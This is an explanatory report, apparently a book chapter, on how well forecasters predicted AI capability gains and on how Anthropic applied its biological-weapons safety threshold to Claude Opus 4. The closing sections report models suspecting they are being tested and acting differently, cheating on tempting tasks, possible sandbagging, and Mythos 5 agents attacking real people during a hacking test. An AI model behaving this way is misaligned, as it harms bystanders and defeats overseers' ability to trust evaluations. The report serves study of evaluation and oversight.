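OpenAI could forecast GPT-4's loss from the results of its own smaller models, but people outside the companies have to work from published test scores. Since 2021, several organisers have asked outsiders for forecasts that specify a test, a date and a number, so that anyone can check them afterwards. Many participants were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier tournaments, mostly about geopolitics. Organisers usually compared them with specialists in the subject being forecast.

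### Competition mathematics

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, commissioned a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. One question was about MATH, a set of mathematics contest problems that his research group had published. The best model at the time solved 6.9% of them. Forecasters competed for $5,000 in prizes by predicting the best score any AI would reach by 30 June of each of the next four years. Their combined forecast for June 2022 was 12.7%, but the best score by then was 50.3%.

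The forecasters had also given probabilities for other scores, and the actual score of 50.3% lay in the far tail of their range, so they were overconfident as well as wrong. The same thing happened with MMLU, the multiple-choice test of academic subjects, where they predicted 57.1% and the best model scored about 68%. Progress was somewhat faster than they expected on a video-recognition test and slower only on the fourth test, which measured whether image-recognition models could withstand deliberately doctored pictures.

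Hypermind's software limited how wide a range forecasters could enter, which may explain part of their overconfidence. But Steinhardt had also paid the forecasting group Samotsvety about $2,500 to predict the MATH score for 2026, using software without that limit. The score reached in 2022 was already at about the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026.

Google published the 50.3% result on the day the question closed. A day earlier, the record was about 7%, and a forecast of 12.7% would have looked slightly optimistic. The record on a single test jumps when a company publishes a better score, so one result can overstate or understate a forecaster's skill.

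Some forecasts were more accurate the following year. In July 2022 Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023. The MATH result, 69.6%, was slightly below his median forecast, at the 41st percentile, and the MMLU result was above it, at the 66th. Forecasters on Metaculus, another forecasting site, did about as well, but Hypermind's forecasters again predicted far too low a score on MMLU.

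The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, held a much larger contest in 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. In it, 169 superforecasters and experts answered 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and tried to persuade one another. One question asked when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given that outcome a probability of 2.3%, and experts 8.6%. Across this question and three about language-model tests, superforecasters gave what happened an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

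The participants were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram by 2024, but it cost $7.50. Their forecast for how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air was at least 30 times the actual amount.

On the 38 questions with known answers, individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the existing trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned rare events or things that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but still did not beat the extended trend.

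### Virology on paper and at the bench

Forecasting errors matter more when the capability in question could be dangerous. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading forecasters estimated how AI would change the risk of an epidemic. They also predicted when a model would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about fixing laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. Most participants said after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey and before the institute published the study.

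The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI passed this test. AI passed it at least five years before most of the experts expected.

In a later experiment, forecasters made the opposite error and overestimated how much language models would help. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Half had only the internet, and the others also had language models from mid-2025, some with their biological safeguards removed. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median prediction of 77 forecasters was that 27% of novices with language models would complete all three tasks, against 12% of those without. In the experiment, 5.2%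 of those with language models and 6.6% of those without completed all three.

These percentages correspond to about four people in one group and five in the other, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. It was very unlikely to miss one as large as forecast, which would have meant about 21 successes among the novices with language models. The virologists were the least accurate, with a median forecast of 40%, while superforecasters predicted 16%.

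Forecasters underestimated how well models would answer questions about laboratory work, but overestimated how much those answers would help a beginner. A beginner also needs manual skill and the ability to notice when something looks wrong. An official who took the virology score as proof that novices could now make viruses would have been wrong about the models of mid-2025, though the experiment cannot establish what later models make possible.

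### A standing panel

A single survey can be out of date by the time it is published, so since 2025 the institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Each month, LEAP puts new questions to AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public.

In the panel's first report (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven famous problems in mathematics, each with a million-dollar prize. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one of them, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The panel's forecast allowed for a solution as early as 2026, but few people seem to have taken so early a date seriously. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated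 it*, cites a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for such a result was about 2054. Todd, a member of the panel, had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

Todd also compared other LEAP forecasts with what happened. On FrontierMath, a collection of very hard problems with known answers, he had predicted a score of 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel. Models reached 40% a year early and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test built from programming contests, he had predicted 23% for the end of 2026, again well above average, but models had scored 53% by the end of 2025. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July.

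Revenue is useful evidence because a company cannot raise it by training a model on benchmark questions. It suggests that customers found the models more useful than forecasters expected, and that the surprises did not come only from how benchmarks measure ability.

### Forecasts that were too fast

People who predict rapid progress have made mistakes too. At the start of 2025 the AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked its readers and followers for forecasts about the coming year. The 421 who replied were not typical, since most were early in AI careers and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI published the results.

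| Question | When the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
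| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Even this group underestimated hacking and revenue and overestimated software repair and public concern, but its forecasts for research problems and hard mathematics were nearly exact. The record shows that people can forecast a year ahead quite well when they start from recent scores and are willing to predict large changes.

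*AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025, set out an unusually fast path to superhuman AI. Two of its creators, Lifland and Kokotajlo, calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress in 2025 had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later revised to 75%. They had expected 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI's speedup of AI research was five months ahead of the scenario's schedule. That conclusion relies on METR's uncertain estimate for a single company, so it is weaker evidence than the test scores.

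The heads of AI companies have often promised too much. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a small online tracker, had settled five predictions by September 2026 and marked four as misses. The misses included Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Because the tracker selects the most prominent claims, its results are weak evidence of how accurate company leaders usually are. Todd judges them more favorably, finding that what they promised within six months tended to arrive in six to 18 months.

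### Why forecasters err

Todd attributes some of his mistakes to thinking linearly. If scores grow exponentially, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, but he had treated it more like a rise from 10% to 12%. Low scores can therefore make a model look much further from success than it is. He also thought the faster progress since 2024 might fade, and set his forecasts about halfway between the old pace and the new one.

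Some forecasters began from old numbers. The AI Digest survey first listed 55% as the best score on SWE-bench Verified, although OpenAI's o3 had reached 71.7%, and the survey's revenue figure dated from August 2024. In the first stage of the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 5% chance that the MATH score would exceed 55% in 2024. Google reported a score of 50.3% at about the time they were answering, and many had not taken it into account. The superforecasters raised their forecasts substantially in the final stage.

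Other information was not public. One participant in both the Hypermind contest and the 2022 tournament later disclosed skipping the MMLU question because they knew GPT-4's score many months before the public did. The other forecasters were estimating a number that already existed inside OpenAI. Developers still keep important information private. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

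Forecasters have also misjudged what companies would publish. Epoch AI found that some had set their forecasts low for Cybench, a test of hacking ability, because they expected companies to avoid advertising high scores. Others relied on how hard the test looked instead of extending the trend in its results.

Sometimes the forecasting question is flawed. Steinhardt's rules for MATH barred calculators. In August 2023 researchers reported a score of 84.3% with a version of GPT-4 that could run its own code, and readers disagreed about whether the result should count. A forecaster could have predicted the technology correctly and still been marked wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise its first LEAP report because of an error over a question that asked panelists to predict the panel's later judgement, which is easy to confuse with their own view of what will happen. In the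 summer of 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress and now works at METR, used her blog, Planned Obsolescence, to reconsider her prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. She found it less clear than she had assumed whether the prediction had failed.

### Measuring progress by the length of tasks

A percentage score on a test has no obvious meaning outside the test and cannot rise above 100. METR tried to solve both problems by measuring models in human working time. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take to do the tasks that the model succeeds at 50% of the time.

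METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures the length of a task. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average, to do each task as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the model. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Some tasks have no reliable timings, so METR uses an expert's estimate.

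The model attempts each task six times, and METR's staff check suspicious successes for cheating. METR then fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the results. One way to write it is:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

P is the chance that a model succeeds at a task that takes a person time t. For each model, the fit gives h, the time horizon, and β, which measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and P is one half.

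Suppose a model has a horizon of two hours and β is 0.6. It would then complete 65% of one-hour tasks and 35% of four-hour tasks. Its success rate would reach 80% on tasks of about 24 minutes. METR also publishes this 80% horizon, which is always much shorter than the 50% horizon.

Finally, METR plots the horizons of successive leading models against their release dates. If the horizon doubles every d months, then after m months it has grown from h₀ to:

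h₀ × 2^(m/d)

A trend that starts at one hour and doubles every seven months reaches about 3.3 hours after one year and about 11 after two. If it doubles every four months, it reaches 8 hours after one year and 64 after two. A three-month disagreement about the doubling time can therefore account for most of the disagreement about where AI will be in two years.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) estimated that o3 had a time horizon of about 110 minutes and that time horizons had doubled every seven months since 2019. Later that year, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* suggested that the doubling time in 2024 may have been four months. After METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, an independent analysis, *METR Time Horizons*, estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year (doubling every 3.6 months), compared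 with threefold a year before 2024.

Forecasts of this trend have been both too high and too low. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had thought it plausible that models would reach a time horizon of eight hours by August 2025. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) reports that this had not happened, and METR put GPT-5 at 2 hours 17 minutes. Within months, progress was faster than expected. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes several successive models from Anthropic and OpenAI as better than its author had expected.

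In January 2026, when the best model had a time horizon of about five hours, Cotra predicted that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. About seven weeks later, in early March, Cotra (2026) called this forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, after METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

LEAP's panelists answered a similar question between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The best 80% horizon was then 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median end-of-year forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts and 3.5 hours from superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

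The panel's longer forecast is harder to defend. The median expert expected the 80% horizon to reach eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it by 2028. The horizon was 3.1 hours in May 2026. If it doubled every four months, it would reach eight hours in October 2026. Even at the old rate of doubling every seven months, it would get there in early 2027. The 2030 forecast therefore assumes that progress will slow sharply, which is possible, but METR had seen no sign of it.

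### Error bars and objections

The range around Cotra's 12-hour figure ran from 5.3 hours to 66. At 5.3 hours, Opus 4.6 would be scarcely better than its predecessor. Sixty-six hours is more than twelve times as long, a difference of over fourteen months of progress at a four-month doubling. The range is so wide because METR had few tasks long enough for the model to fail. Researchers call this saturation, when models score so close to a test's maximum that the test no longer distinguishes between them.

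As models come to complete most of the tasks in a test set, small decisions in the analysis affect the results more. When METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake in March, its estimates of recent models' 50% time horizons fell by up to 20%, while its estimates for earlier models changed less. METR added Mythos Preview in May and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had then.

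In November METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article, reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially while models remained weaker at tasks that call for judgement. For instance, METR had asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The best-supported current figure is therefore a growth rate. On software tasks that a computer can mark, the length of task that models can manage is doubling roughly every four months, but nobody has a precise figure for the length the best models can manage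 now.

Critics disagree about how much even the rate means. *How to game the METR plot* argues that the choice of a logistic curve almost guarantees a steady trend, because a new model that solves one more long task will land near the line. It also points out that METR tends to add models it expects to push the frontier. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician William Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks which take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

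In the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the trend by varying how METR treats the human task times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were much less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could make them 2.3 times too high or too low. One possible bias remains untested. If METR assigned its best people to the hardest tasks, it would have underestimated how long those tasks take, and the true doubling time could be different.

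These results make the trend more reliable for comparing this year's models with last year's than for judging what a model can do in an office. METR itself warns against the second use. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear answers, and the human completion times it uses are closer to those of a new hire than of someone who already knows the project. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5 always succeeded on roughly a third of tasks of about that length, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

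### A test that lasted eight months

The ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, in March 2026. People could solve all of its environments, but the best AI models scored under 1%. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in November and that the foundation verified the score.

Astra achieved this in a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models, but scored 70.3% in the standard one. An official who had seen only the standard result would have concluded that the model still could not do nearly a third of the test. The difference comes from elicitation, since the same model produced both scores.

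In eight months, ARC-AGI-3 went from too hard to distinguish between leading models to too easy, at least in the adapted setup. A ministry that checked the score once a year could have missed the entire rise. The test can still identify weaker models, but it can't give warning of advances beyond Astra.

Replacing outdated tests is slow and expensive, especially with METR's method. To time a 40-hour task with three people, METR has to pay for 120 hours of skilled work, and if horizons double every four months, the tasks it needs must double in length just as fast. METR also says that evaluating a model usually takes at least one to two weeks, and that it does not measure every notable release.

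### What a government can do with a forecast

The simplest lesson for officials is to assume the recent trend will continue unless they have a specific reason to expect a change. The 2022 tournament and the results of LEAP's time-horizon forecasts both support this. Officials also have reason to plan for a result well above the trend, because Google's jump on MATH came from a single publication. A combined forecast from many people is usually better than one adviser's opinion, and it needs updating every few months.

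Conditional forecasts, which estimate what would follow if a model passed a certain test, may be more useful than predicted dates. Officials can use them to prepare a response without knowing when the model will pass. METR (2025) asked experts and superforecasters how likely it was that AI progress would become three times as fast. When they assumed that AI systems had outperformed human researchers on month-long projects, the median answer rose to 20.5% among experts and 18% among superforecasters. The participants thought they would learn little from success on day-long tasks, since many already expected it by 2027. A government that could fund only one new test would therefore learn more from testing month-long projects.

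The epidemic study shows how this could work for safeguards. The median expert put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and at 0.4% if there were also better protection against misuse of the models and compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders. A government could have started requiring screening based on that comparison, whether it expected AI to reach this ability in 2025 or 2035. It would still have to keep testing models, because the virology result arrived when experts thought it was years away.

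The comparison between the percentages is more trustworthy than the exact figures. A single year's events can't show whether an estimate of 0.3% annual risk was accurate, and the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no relation between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their views on catastrophic risk. On present evidence, officials can't use a forecaster's success at predicting test scores to decide whose estimate of catastrophic risk to believe.

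Quicker forecasts are becoming available. In the summer of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's test of general forecasting. A ministry could have such a model revise hundreds of predictions every day. Daily revisions would help with outdated information, but not with unpublished results or abilities nobody has thought to ask about.

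## Claude Opus 4: a developer that could not tell whether a danger line had been crossed

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards than it had used for any earlier model. Its tests had not settled whether the model could give meaningful help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. The forecasters who misjudged when AI would match expert virologists were guessing about models that did not exist yet, but Anthropic was uncertain even though it had the model and could test it without its safeguards.

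### Thresholds in company policies

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or hold a model back. Anthropic published its first thresholds in September 2023, in its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Anthropic, as summarised in *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports*, OpenAI and Google DeepMind introduced broadly comparable policies within months. A threshold lets a company decide how to respond before it has a finished product and a launch date, which make caution harder.

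Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) took effect on 14 May, shortly before the launch. It grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Anthropic had released all its earlier models under ASL-2, which included training a model to refuse dangerous requests and guarding its weights against opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 added defences against persistent misuse and against skilled attackers who didn't work for a state. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a model needed ASL-3 if it could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The ASL-4 threshold concerned help to state weapons programmes, and Anthropic was confident that Opus 4 fell well short of it.

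The ASL-3 threshold is hard to apply because it depends on whether a model would help "significantly". Nobody can measure that directly, so Anthropic had to choose proxy tests and decide what score on each would be too high.

### Ruling in and ruling out

Anthropic's system card for Opus 4 distinguishes rule-in tests from rule-out tests. Rule-in tests are hard enough that a model which reliably passes one must have crossed the danger threshold, while rule-out tests are easy enough that failing one means the model must still be below it. Many models will pass the easy test and fail the hard one, in which case the results don't show which side of the threshold they are on. On two sets of virology tasks, for example, Anthropic took a score under 50% as ruling the danger out and a score over 80% as ruling it in, and said scores in between called for further evaluation.

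The policy applied ASL-3 to any model that had reached the threshold. As Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains, it also applied ASL-3 to any model that the company had not yet found to be sufficiently far below the threshold, so ASL-3 applied even when the company was unsure whether a model had reached it.

Anthropic had practical reasons to work this way. The most convincing proof would be an experiment in which novices used the model to make a weapon, which nobody could responsibly run. The nearest substitutes, trials with human participants, are much slower and more complicated than automated tests. Anthropic also found that the closer a model is to a threshold, the longer it takes to determine whether the model has crossed it. A company that waited for proof would be selling the model without the extra safeguards in the meantime.

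The costs are also very unequal. Let p be the chance that a model is over the line, H the expected harm if it is, s the share of that harm the safeguards would prevent, and C their cost. The safeguards are worth having when:

p × s × H > C

Suppose the harm would cost 1,000 times as much as the safeguards, and the safeguards would prevent half of it. The safeguards are then worth having if p is above 0.2%. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but for harms on the scale of an epidemic, a rule that required p to be close to 100% before safeguards were applied would be hard to defend.

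### The evidence on Opus 4

A human uplift trial compares people who have a model with people who don't. For Opus 4, Anthropic hired groups of eight to ten people and gave them up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Staff at the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The participants did no laboratory work.

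The control group scored 25% on average, people with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and people with Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic measures uplift by dividing the score with the model by the score without it, which gives 2.53 for Opus 4. It had judged that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's uplift was within the acceptable range, but Anthropic considered it too close to 2.8 to rely on.

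The size of the trial supports that judgement. Anthropic gives both averages as plus or minus 13 points. If this is the uncertainty in each average, the true ratio could be anywhere from 1.3 (50 divided by 38) to 6.3 (76 divided by 12). If it is the spread among participants, each average, taken from a group of nine, would be uncertain by about 4 points, and a typical error would still put the ratio anywhere from 2.1 to 3.0.

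The trial also could not have shown that the model had crossed the danger line. The control group scored 25%, so even a perfect score with the model would have been only a fourfold uplift, below Anthropic's main line. Anthropic's alternative line, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, was also unreachable if it means a gain of 80 points, because the largest possible gain was 75.

The other tests gave conflicting answers:

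| Evidence | Anthropic's line | Result for Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | Uplift of 2.8 or less is acceptable; 5 or more is a significant risk | 2.53 |
| First set of virology tasks | Under 50% rules out; over 80% rules in | 83% |
| Second set of virology tasks | Under 50% rules out; over 80% rules in | 72% |
| 33 questions on weapons knowledge | Better than experts on at least 27 | 17 |
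| Virology Capabilities Test | Average expert score of 22.1% | Above the line |
| Four tests of laboratory knowledge | Human level on all four | Human level on three |

Several of these results are weaker than they look. The score of 83% counted the best of five attempts. The Virology Capabilities Test was no longer informative because Anthropic's previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had already beaten the experts. On the knowledge questions, Sonnet 3.7 scored 18 and the stronger Opus 4 scored 17, but Anthropic considered the marking unreliable because people did it by hand.

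Anthropic also used expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help out of a model. Deloitte's biosecurity staff spent three days on this and found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk at some steps towards a weapon, but still made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers. Some outside testers told Anthropic that Opus 4 performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before. These reports, together with the clear improvement over Sonnet 3.7, seem to have influenced the decision more than any single score.

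Anthropic admitted that it did not know how well written plans predict what people can do in a laboratory. A later experiment with 153 novices, in which mid-2025 models gave no detectable help with laboratory work, suggests that they predict it poorly. Opus 4 may therefore have been below the threshold. But the experiment covered only some of the steps an attacker would need, and its results came too late to inform the decision in May 2025.

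When Anthropic launched Sonnet 3.7 that February, it noted some improvement on weapons-related tests and warned that its next models might need stronger safeguards. It then decided to prepare ASL-3 for the next model whether or not tests showed a need. Some officials knew more than the public because Anthropic left sensitive results out of the system card but shared its full assessment with the organisations that tested the model before release. Anthropic ran no specific tests of its own for chemical weapons and drew on analysis by AISI and the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called.

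The US government knew more than Anthropic about the nuclear risks of the company's models. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's warheads, helped test the models but told Anthropic only its general findings because the details were secret.

### OpenAI's "High" rating, and thresholds since

OpenAI made a very similar decision two months later, in July 2025, about ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks with a web browser and other tools. It rated the model "High" in biology, which under its Preparedness Framework means that the model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI said in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model met this definition and that the rating was a precaution.

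Anthropic had published more direct evidence. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of seven developers that month, lists one trial for Anthropic and none for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Zhipu AI. A company that has run no such trial may say it "cannot rule out" a danger only because it has not looked very hard.

Anthropic has since rewritten its policy several times. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) introduced Risk Reports, in which the company makes its overall case that the danger is acceptable, and provided for outside review of them. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the trust that helps oversee it the power to request these reviews and approve the reviewers. In May, Anthropic revised its threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons. By July, an appendix to *Responsible Scaling Policy Version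 3.4* (2026) contained a set of notes on the safety levels that had governed Opus 4.

In practice, a threshold now often determines who may use which version of a model. Anthropic's strongest model of November 2026 comes in two versions, and Claude Fable 5.2 has tighter restrictions on biology and hacking than Claude Mythos 5.2. An earlier Mythos model went only to approved organisations, some of them through a verification programme for life scientists (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). OpenAI released its Astra model in September although it rated the model's hacking ability as "critical".

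The uncertainty now concerns Anthropic's second biology threshold, CB-2. In one exercise for Mythos 5.2, expert teams worked on two scientific problems with the model's help. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model. The equivalent estimate for work done with Claude Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged what was new or important. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold.

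Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with that conclusion but objects that Anthropic has not explained what result would have led to a different one. He doubts that the method will identify in advance the model that crosses the line, since each model is only modestly better than the last. The system card for Opus 4 had already warned of this "frog-boiling effect", in which a line is crossed unnoticed through a series of small steps. Without a published figure, outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic has ruled the danger out or merely thinks it unlikely.

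### Why more testing does not settle the matter

More tests would have narrowed the uncertainty about Opus 4, but few people can run good ones. Testers must know enough biology to recognise a workable plan, and a company must trust them with an unprotected model. For Opus 4, Deloitte's staff graded the uplift trial, carried out the red-teaming, wrote the knowledge questions and helped design the virology tasks. A mistaken assumption at one firm could therefore have affected most of the evidence. For the red-teaming that checked whether the model could help experts design new weapons, Anthropic relied on one specialist's conversations with it over two days.

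Testers also have little time. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that some testers say they now get days with a model before its release, where they used to get weeks. An eight-week laboratory trial cannot fit into that schedule. Testers also often share one connection to the model and soon reach its usage limit. Harder tests can be very expensive to build, too. One testing company calculated that a more demanding hacking test would require buying secret software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each.

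A short test can miss behaviour that takes time to appear. Anthropic reviewed Claude Mythos Preview for 24 hours before letting its staff use it widely as an agent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most worrying behaviour appeared only after this review, during monitored internal use.

Testing before release also depends largely on the developer's goodwill. Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, told Axios that companies give access voluntarily and "you have to stay on their good side". He attributes the short schedules and limited access to this. A tester who publishes an embarrassing result may worry about losing access to the next model. Governments also depend on this goodwill. Jones reports that in September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to AISI, which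 it had never done before. AISI tested OpenAI's Astra at about the same time, so its staff could have tested Mythos 5.1.

Testers can also have accidents. During an AISI hacking test in July 2026, AI agents with internet access acted against real people who had nothing to do with the test. AISI stopped its most dangerous hacking tests while it tightened its controls. It could not resume most of its testing until around the start of October, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

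Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that outsiders should test models during training, because a badly behaved model can do harm before release. Earlier access would give testers more time, but it would not help with a model that behaves differently because it suspects a test.

### Models that suspect a test

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends rather than what it can do. The figure counts cases where the model considered this possibility, not cases where it was convinced of it.

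The finding still makes good behaviour in these tests much less reassuring, because testers have very few runs without suspicion to compare with the rest, only about 40 in every 1,000. If an unsuspecting model misbehaved 2% of the time, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in 40 runs would be 0.98^40, or about 45%. Those 40 runs may also be unusual in other ways, since something about them kept the model from suspecting a test.

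A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters only if it changes what the model does, and Anthropic has published little about that effect. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that in 43% of the company's own audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, and 36% for Opus 5.5, a judge found signs inside the model that awareness of a test had shaped a specific choice. The system card gives little or no estimate of how large the effect was or whether it made the model behave better or worse.

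OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' responses to warnings and restrictions in tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose shifted the results substantially, in one direction if the stated purpose was correct and in the opposite direction if it was incorrect.

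A small experiment on Fable 5.2 may fit OpenAI's finding quite well, though it seems at first to contradict it. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task designed to tempt the model into cheating and added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The model's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The result may still fit OpenAI's finding because the added line also revealed what the test was measuring. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

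The same uncertainty arose after the July accident, when newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, the model involved. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement. Better training would improve the models' behaviour with users too, but if they behaved better because they knew they were being tested, users may not see the improvement.

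Bad behaviour in a test is still good evidence, even if the model treated the situation as a simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the July test and found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, without good grounds, that its human targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it told the researchers, when they asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

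The danger for capability thresholds is sandbagging, where a model does worse in a test than it does elsewhere. A model can fail a test on purpose but cannot pass one without having the capability, so suspected sandbagging weakens tests meant to rule a capability out more than tests meant to rule it in. Most of Anthropic's tests for Opus 4 were meant to rule capabilities out. A company that applied the Opus 4 rule strictly would have to take precautions more often as its models became better at recognising tests. AISI's testers did not fully foresee how fast this would become a problem. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

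### What a precaution is worth

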